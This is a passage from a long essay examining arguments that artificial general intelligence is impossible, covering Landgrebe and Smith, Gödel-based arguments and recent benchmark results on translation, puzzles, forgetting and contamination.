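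People lack this guarantee too, because everyone's experience is a finite sample of the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. But if so, a physical system can cope with such processes without first having an adequate model of them, so they need some other reason why a computer could not.

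### Two replies from theory

Defenders of AGI also cite test scores, which Landgrebe and Smith distrust, but two of the replies to their argument are purely theoretical. One rests on the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. Take any continuous function f over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε. Then there is a neural network g, with a single layer of units between its input and its output, such that

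|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range

Suppose a neural network takes the time of day as input and gives the temperature as output. One unit can produce a step up and another a step down, and together they make a block between two chosen times. The network can trace the day's temperatures roughly with 24 blocks, one for each hour, or closely with 1,440, one for each minute. Those who argue that general-purpose AI is feasible infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, a large enough network can represent it.

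Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorem shows only that the right network exists, not that training on finite data would find it. For every function, some network approximates it, which resembles reading A but falls well short of reading B. The network may also be far too large to build, since tracing a function of 100 yes-or-no inputs block by block could take about 10^30 blocks. A lookup table can also approximate any such function, so the theorem gives no special reason to expect intelligence from neural networks.

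Their other objections to the theorem are weaker. They say that it covers only fixed functions over bounded ranges, whereas natural systems are open and shifting, and that a stable function from situations to behaviour may not exist. But a person has a finite number of nerve fibres and lives for about a century at most, so what she can perceive is bounded. A stable function can also describe someone who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday, if it takes her whole history as its input. Landgrebe and Smith themselves conclude that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck".

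Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, also thinks that the theorem addresses the wrong question, because neural networks are static and cannot restructure themselves. Bui concludes that AGI can't emerge from current kinds of network at any scale. But Bui also outlines principles for genuine machine intelligence, so the objection applies to one design and doesn't support the claim that every design must fail.

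The second theoretical reply is an argument from physics that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. According to the Church–Turing thesis of the 1930s, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

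Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture. Their main answer, though, is that it assumes someone already has the equations and the starting state. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes according to

state at time t = e^(−iHt/ħ) · starting state

where H describes the energy of the system, including the forces between its particles, and ħ is a constant of nature. For a brain, H and the starting state would have to cover about 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements. An ordinary computer could not store the result anyway. An exact description of just 50 particles with two possible states each takes about 10^15 numbers, and every extra particle doubles that.

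So the principle offers no practical route to AGI, although if it is true, AGI is not infeasible in the two strictest senses. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But people do their jobs without predicting an open environment either, and a simulation that did everything a competent adult does would be an AGI on most definitions.

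Their answer on the brain's equations also changes their claim. In the book, "impossible" mainly means mathematically impossible, like an algorithm for the halting problem, and they say explicitly that shortcomings in data or hardware are not the cause. In the 2026 paper, they say that the dynamics of a complex system may well be computable once known, but that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. This is a shortage of data, which might still rule out AGI, but only if building it requires that information.

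### Whether the model has to be perfect

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, had already objected that the book shows only a practical impossibility. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023) distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but give evidence only for the weaker one. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction, and the book contains no similar proof.

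Instead, the book cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that nobody would ever find a way to model such systems, and says that doing so would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also rejects the book's comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists dismiss perpetual motion because it would break well-established laws. Nobody has identified a law that an intelligent machine would break, and brains are intelligent without breaking any.

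Rapaport's other main objection is that an AGI would not need a perfect model. Every model has to leave something out, because a thinker who attended to every detail could never act. A balloonist doesn't need to know what each atom of hot air is doing. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks it matters more whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also give examples of machines failing in conversation, such as missing a pun or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes make the same mistakes.

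Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that perfection plays no part in their argument, because nobody knows how to emulate human intelligence at any level of exactness. They also defend their use of turbulence as an example of something mathematicians cannot fully model, noting that it occurs in the blood vessels that supply the brain. But their argument then depends on what they mean by an "adequate" model. An AGI doesn't need a nearly perfect one, and if the model only has to be good enough for a machine to do what people do, step 3 is a forecast about how far engineers will get.

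Engineers have had both successes and failures with systems they cannot model exactly. Airliners fly safely through turbulent air. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) mentions two NASA missions: DART, which crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back material from another. The equations for even three bodies under gravity have no general exact solution, so the navigators used approximations.

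One forecast in the book has held up poorly. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year the book came out. Rapaport thought ChatGPT's replies arguably met this standard, although he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it did not understand its own replies.

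### Matching a skill without copying the brain

Step 4 of Landgrebe and Smith's argument says that an AGI must emulate the human brain, but machines often match a human or animal skill by different means. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. A calculator multiplies without a model of how people multiply. Landgrebe and Smith accept this for narrow skills, and they call DeepMind's Go program a stunning achievement. But they think general intelligence is different, because a general machine would have to cope with a world full of complex systems, such as storms, markets and people.

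Simon argues that Landgrebe and Smith use the word "cope" in two senses. Individuals don't predict hurricanes or stock market crashes, and the best tools for coping with a hurricane are imperfect computer models. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the storm, then people can't cope. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, as people do, then a machine might cope too. Either way, Landgrebe and Smith have not identified something that people can do but machines can't.

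Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. Forecasters can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Suppose any error in a simulation of one woman's brain doubles every second. An error of one part in a million would grow as large as the signal itself in about 20 seconds. The simulation would soon stop predicting her next thought, but it might still think as well as she does. This divergence would matter greatly to someone who hoped to live on as a digital copy of herself, but an AGI doesn't have to copy a particular person.

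Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that only a complex system can be intelligent and that no program is one. Simon doubts this as well. In Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. These rules are short, yet no general procedure can predict whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out. Neural networks also behave like complex systems during training, when their weights keep changing and can settle at different values depending on where they started. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only resemble complex systems in their output. But the definitions of AGI in this dispute concern what a system can do or learn, so similar output would be enough.

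### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

An older argument goes further, concluding that human thought isn't computation at all. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) ranks it as the most mathematically rigorous argument against computational theories of the mind.

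The argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns any set of rules that a computer could apply to prove statements of arithmetic. Such rules are consistent if they never prove both a statement and its opposite. If they cover basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that is true exactly when the rules do not prove G.

1. Suppose the rules do prove G. Then G is false, because a proof of it exists.
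2. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that basic arithmetic can describe, so the rules can also prove that this proof exists, and hence that G is false. The rules are therefore inconsistent.
3. So if the rules are consistent, they do not prove G, which is exactly the condition for G to be true.

G comes from a diagonal argument, like the sequence that defeats a given predictor. Lucas applies the theorem to people. Suppose someone claims that a program can do all the arithmetic a certain mathematician can. The program follows rules, so there is a statement G that it cannot prove. But the mathematician can follow the three steps and see that G is true. Lucas concludes that she can do something the program can't, and that the same is true of every other program.

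The standard reply is that the steps prove only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and the program can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the program is consistent. If it reproduces all her mathematical reasoning, she has to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction, and nobody can simply assume this. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles that seemed beyond doubt, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. The mathematician would also have to know which program describes her, and that program might be too long for anyone to understand.

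The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. That is no reason to conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Alan Turing had responded to a similar objection in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepted that every machine of a certain kind must fail on some question, but noted that nobody had proved people free of such limits. People often give wrong answers, he wrote, so they shouldn't be too pleased when a machine does. Finding a question that one machine gets wrong also doesn't defeat all machines, because another may be able to answer it. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems of rules, so a program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them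 can assert the Gödel sentence G as easily as a person can.

Penrose tries to avoid relying on one fallible person by asking what mathematicians in general can establish beyond doubt. He concludes that they do not use any algorithm that they could know to be sound. They could still use an algorithm that they can't know to be sound, or one that sometimes goes wrong. Penrose considers these options implausible, partly because our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics, so evolution would not have selected an algorithm for it. But evolution could have selected more general reasoning abilities that people later applied to mathematics, as they applied older abilities to driving.

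Gödel himself was more cautious, arguing in a 1951 lecture that either no program can match human mathematical reasoning or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. A contributor to Mind Matters (2019) claimed that any literal reading of Gödel's theorem implies that AGI is impossible. But the theorem does not establish whether people can recognise the truths that a consistent set of rules misses, and Lucas and Penrose need the premise that people can.

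Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, says that only a mathematical proof could show that some part of human thought is not computable, and that no proposed proof has been generally accepted. Such a proof would first need a precise definition of that part of thought, like the one Turing gave for the halting problem.

### Machines that are not computers

Keller, who used the diagonal proof to argue that learning algorithms have blind spots, also argues that people go beyond algorithms because they do mathematics and write programs, which involves some problems that no algorithm can solve in every case. But people can't solve every case either. One such problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops if it finds them.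 Proving that it never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Programs, like people, can settle some cases of the halting problem but not others.

Keller also cites physical systems about which some questions can't be answered by any algorithm. The best-known result concerns idealised materials of infinite size, so it doesn't show that a brain does anything uncomputable. In June 2026, Keller (2026), in *Creativistic Philosophy*, applied his view to AI coding agents, which now do more and more programming, and argued that no universal algorithm can cover all of it. He had earlier explained that a program that writes other programs must either miss some that work or produce some that never finish. Human programmers also write programs that never finish, so an AI agent could have this flaw and still do their job.

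Even if these arguments were sound, they would not all rule out AGI, because a machine doesn't have to be a computer. Lucas's argument applies only to machines that follow fixed rules. Penrose suspects that the brain relies on an undiscovered physical process that no computer can simulate. If he is right, AGI would require new physics, but once the process was discovered, engineers might be able to build a device that uses it.

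Keller thinks engineers could build a machine that goes beyond algorithms, but he expects it to be error-prone, uncontrollable and slow. Ordinary programs are fast because they exploit known patterns, whereas a machine that looks for something new has no such guide and can consider only a little information at a time. Keller thinks this is why human consciousness is so narrow. He concludes that the machine would do no better than a team of programmers with equally powerful computers. But he compares creative search with algorithms that exploit a known pattern, which doesn't establish how fast creative search can be. A device might try out new ideas a thousand times faster than the team.

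Landgrebe and Smith are the only ones who rule out other kinds of machine as well. They say that nobody can create a new kind of intelligence by engineering a complex system that is not a machine, since engineers would first need a model of the system. Yet people have often made things they could not model. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and shepherds bred sheepdogs without a theory of the canine brain. Simon mentions neural organoids, clusters of living nerve cells grown in laboratories.

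Landgrebe and Smith might answer that growing or breeding is not engineering. But AI developers don't work out a neural network's weights from a theory of the task either. They choose the data, the network's design and a measure of error, and training finds the weights. If growing a sheepdog doesn't count as engineering, training a network may not count either, and the impossibility of engineering intelligence would not rule out training it.

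## What tests show about one system learning many skills

Defenders of general AI often answer Landgrebe and Smith by pointing to test scores, which have risen very fast. The scores measure three different things. Some tests measure skills a trained system already has, such as solving hard mathematics problems. Others measure whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task from material in the prompt. A third kind measures how well a system does a new task after further training on it.

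The skills a system already has are evidence about reading C, in which one trained system has every skill. Its ability to learn from a prompt or from further training is evidence about reading B, in which one learning method can master any skill. Further training is also evidence about C, because a system that loses an old skill whenever it gains a new one will never have them all.

### What one model can already do

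OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a computer security test, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Astra with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on four other kinds of work.

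| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 68.1% | 74.6% |
| RoboDojo | Controlling a simulated two-armed robot | 29.8% | 64.9% |

The science score in the last column is for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic also says Mythos found a new way to predict the structure of a capsid, the protein shell that carries a gene therapy, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted.

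One trained system can have skills as different as advanced mathematics and robot control, so reading C is true for more skills than any earlier program had. But the systems still have gaps in their skills, and these are hard to predict. Fable beats Astra by about four points on software and by 35 on robots. The percentages also don't show how the models compare with people. A score of 51 percent on business workflows would be excellent if trained office workers scored 40 percent, but poor if they scored 95.

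In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes giving Fable 5.2 a mixture of jobs. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard, for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he told it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to find park and water projects that equipment sellers might bid for. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He calls Fable "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so it is a much lower standard than reading C, and the model still narrowly misses it.

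### Learning a language from one book

The experiments closest to Smith-Ruiu's Karakalpak case use Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. In the Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) test, which *Cartridges* (2025) describes, a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the first models tested did fairly well, but worse than a person who did not speak Kalamang and used the same materials.

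Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubt that this human score is a good yardstick, because the person could learn from the test sentences while translating them. To find out which part of the book the models had learned from, they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either the translated examples or the grammatical explanations. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

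| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of its benefit. Given only the examples, with word-by-word glosses, Gemini scored 33.7 translating into Kalamang and 32.8 into English, within two points of its scores with the whole book. A small translation program trained on the book's sentences also came within 0.2 points of Gemini's whole-book score when translating into Kalamang.

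This counts against the claim that models learn a language as a linguist does, by reading about its grammar and applying the rules. It counts much less against reading B, which doesn't require any particular way of learning. Children also learn their first language from examples rather than from grammar books.

Petty and colleagues found that models can use grammar rules to a limited extent. They invented pairs of languages with new vocabularies, so that the languages could not have appeared in training data. Each rule gives the form of a phrase in both languages. For example, five rules are enough to turn "I open the box" into the Japanese "watashi wa hako wo akemasu", with the verb at the end. Given the rules, GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammars were small and the sentences short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of words towards the several thousand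 that a human language needs. This fits with the Kalamang result, since a 500-page grammar written for linguists contains many complicated rules.

Work since GPT-5's release in 2025 has tried to improve the learning itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to make better use of reference material. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, example sentences and passages of grammar, and they rewarded the model for translations close to a reference translation. Kalamang was not among the training languages. The table gives the scores, from 0 to 1, for translating into it when they left out parts of the material in both training and testing.

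| Reference material | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 0.346 |
| Without grammar | 0.332 |
| Without sentences | 0.273 |
| Without dictionary | 0.263 |
| None | 0.170 |

Grammar again made the least difference. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites similar findings for other languages, including a study in which prompting the model to reason step by step about grammar made its translations worse. *Speaking of Language* (2026) says a dictionary and a full grammar book together yield "almost usable translations" into English from Kalamang and a few other languages with little data.

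Translating short sentences with a dictionary is only part of what Smith-Ruiu has in mind, which includes learning to converse. But a model that has practised on some unfamiliar languages gets better at others from unrelated families, so it is partly learning how to learn a language. A learner would need that ability to satisfy reading B without endless data for each skill.

### Puzzles and games nobody has seen

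Learning a new language is an imperfect test of learning because a model may already know a related one. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to avoid this by using abstract puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The designers want each test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

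In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based video games without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is, then reach the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

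(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115 percent. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25 percent, and if it takes 100, it gets 1 percent. Actions spent exploring count as well, so the test rewards learning quickly.

Models improved quickly on this test. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. A few months later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at other things. Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led in December with 81.2 percent.

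Those last two scores come from the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Several models score much higher with an adapter that preserves their reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Standard software | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard software makes it easier to compare different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because it lets the model remember its reasoning from earlier moves, as a human player does. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves.

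AI can now solve most of the older grid puzzles too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) noted that language models scored above 90 percent in many subjects on a standard knowledge test but below 20 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were separate challenges. The best score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. The winning system had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

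These results are the best evidence so far that a fixed trained system can learn something new about as efficiently as a person. They also answer an objection LeCun made in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he suggested that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. An unfamiliar game without instructions is such a problem, although a developer can still train a model on other games of the same type.

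However, the evidence covers a narrow kind of learning. Each game has a few fixed rules and takes one sitting to finish, so none resembles a radiologist's years of training. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, so some of the puzzles don't require broad intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC organisers say a perfect score is not proof of AGI, because closed and predictable puzzles lack the complexity of the real world.

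### Adding a skill without losing others

A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it. To make a skill permanent, developers usually train the model further, which changes weights that its old skills also depend on. This can make the model lose an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Šnajdr and colleagues found something similar. They also trained the same small model by ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given translations. Much of the training material was in varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland. The table compares both kinds of training with the original model. It covers the Romansh varieties used in training and five languages from unrelated families that were not. All the models had reference material in the prompt.

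| Further training | Practised Romansh varieties | Five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Training by reward | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the best Romansh translator but halved the average score on the unrelated languages. Šnajdr and colleagues think this training may have made the model worse at using a dictionary and examples for a language it didn't know. Training by reward improved scores on both Romansh and the unrelated languages. A model can therefore learn a new skill without losing an old one, and how much it loses depends on how its developers train it.

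Developers can also avoid forgetting altogether by keeping the original weights unchanged and storing each new skill in a small set of extra weights. If each set is 0.1 percent of the model's size, adding a thousand skills doubles the size. This method is clumsy because the new skills can't improve one another, but it shows that forgetting does not rule out reading C for a finite list of skills.

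Whether a general model can match a specialist is a separate question, and results are mixed. *TatBLiMP* (2026) tests models on the grammar of Tatar, a relative of Karakalpak, with 1,248 pairs of sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Share of pairs right |
|---|---|
| Two small models trained for Tatar | about 0.97 |
| A medium-sized model adapted to Tatar | 0.96 |
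| Gemma-4-31B | 0.924 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.811 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.803 |

The smallest specialist has 125 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the last model in the table. On some constructions, the large general models did hardly better than chance, while the Tatar models did far better. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialists, although the large models in the table are not the strongest of late 2026. But the adapted model came within a point or so of the best specialists, as reading B would predict, so it is a counterexample to any claim that a system must specialise from the start. Its Tatar score can't show whether the adaptation damaged its other skills.

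In robot control, by contrast, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo than most AI systems built specifically to control robots, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic also says the model is skilled at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. So a general model can beat specialists when the specialists are still weak and the task draws on abilities the general model already has, such as interpreting images and planning.

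R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is betting on one model for nearly everything, partly because maintaining several is expensive when computing is scarce. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus prefers specialised systems. His favourite is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. AlphaFold's success shows that specialised systems can be very good, but it doesn't show that general-purpose AI is infeasible.

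Current systems also learn little from their own experience after release. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience. A model with fixed weights doesn't get better at a job by doing it, as a plumber does. It starts each job with the same skills, apart from any notes its software has kept. This is a serious shortcoming under any definition of AGI based on learning. However, it concerns how companies deploy these models, and the experiments with further training show that models can learn new skills when someone updates their weights.

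### Whether models have seen the answers

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reply that the scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects and checks the fixes with each project's own tests. Top models reached nearly 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting this score in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

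Memorised solutions make a model's score on SWE-bench Verified too high, while the tests in many of the flawed problems make it too low by rejecting correct solutions. The benchmark has 500 problems, so if none of the 82 flawed ones could be passed without memorisation, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 percent. The audit covered only problems that a model had failed, so 59.4 percent is not the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark.

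A harder test, SWE-bench Pro, uses private code from companies to make memorising difficult. Leading models scored about 23 percent when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the longer, harder tasks explain part of the difference. Models have improved since. On FrontierSWE v2, another software test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent, up from 56.3 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This improvement shows that a low first score is a poor guide to how the next models will do, though the tests differ too much to tell how far scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen.

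Landgrebe and Smith also criticise Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company enters 20 equally good versions and luck typically shifts a rating by 10 points either way, the highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. A review of 55 studies found that no method reliably detects whether a model has seen a test's answers in training.

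This is a good reason to distrust any single score on a public test, but several results do not depend on public answers. ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden so that models cannot memorise them, and Petty and colleagues generated their languages from scratch. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof could not have been in any model's training data, because nobody had written one before.

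Even when a test's questions are hidden, a company can build thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train its model on them, which prepares the model better for the hidden games than for other kinds of tasks. Landgrebe and Smith call a related problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If B is read as covering only games like these, practice is harmless, since B is about learning from practice. The problem arises when someone treats the score as evidence about skills that are very different from those the practice games require.

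### Whether general AI has already arrived

In a 2026 dispute in Nature, Chen and colleagues drew a bolder inference from test scores, arguing that AGI already exists. Their evidence included machines that pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on particular tasks with general intelligence.

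They first complain that people have weakened the definition of AGI. They say it originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and they cite Legg and Hutter. But at its fullest, Legg and Hutter's definition covers every computable environment, so humans fail it too. A fairer version of the complaint is that Chen and colleagues defend a definition based on performance, while many people in the field have in mind one based on learning. Passing the Turing test shows that a model can already converse, but not whether it could learn a trade.

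Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes that they reason abstractly. In an experiment on judging news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin, people often withheld judgement or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

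The pigeon example shows that a narrow test can't reveal a broad ability in people or machines. The news experiment, however, used testing to find a real difference in behaviour. Knowing when to withhold judgement is a skill, and models that lack it are worse at evaluating sources. This counts against reading C for those models, but it doesn't show that a process unlike human thought could never produce the full range of human skills.

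Skeptics also point to AI's modest effects on the economy. They cite studies from 2023 that found AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, and an estimate that it would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Real work is a better test than most benchmarks because it is long, varied and hard to game. But the models in the 2023 studies were far weaker than Fable 5.2 or Astra, and firms take years to reorganise around any new technology. So although the economic figures are good evidence that AGI hadn't arrived by the time of the studies, they are weak evidence about whether it is feasible.

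The evidence for general AI is weakest in physical work. LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and no test mentioned so far holds robots to that standard of efficiency. Fable's 64.9 percent on RoboDojo comes from a simulation. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But sorting parts is a single job in a well-organised place, and at that rate a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would still make 40 mistakes. The result is better evidence that a general approach to robots can reach working factories than that it can teach a robot any manual skill.

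### What a finite set of tests can settle

Even perfect tests could not prove reading B or C for every skill, because each test examines one method or one system on a limited number of skills. Astra could pass 10,000 tests and still lack a skill nobody tested. If it fails one, it does not have every skill, but another system still might. A failure is even weaker evidence against B, because the same method might succeed with more training or better data. In the spring, for example, models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether they can learn unfamiliar games, but by September such models could learn some.

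If the claim covers only a definite list of skills, testing can get much further. Suppose someone wrote down all the skills in a range of human jobs, and testers drew 100 of them at random. A system that lacked 3 percent or more of the skills on the list would pass all 100 tests less than 5 percent of the time, since

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

So a perfect result would be good evidence that the system has more than 97 percent of the skills on the list, however long the list is, as long as the tested skills were drawn at random.

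Existing benchmarks don't sample skills at random. Test designers favour tasks that a computer can set and mark, so they test mathematics, code and puzzles much more often than nursing, plumbing or calming an angry customer. ARC-AGI has the opposite bias, because its designers look for things that machines do badly. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether a system can create new ideas. The first models to take it may well score close to zero, as the first models did on ARC-AGI-3, which would show that they lacked that skill when they were tested.
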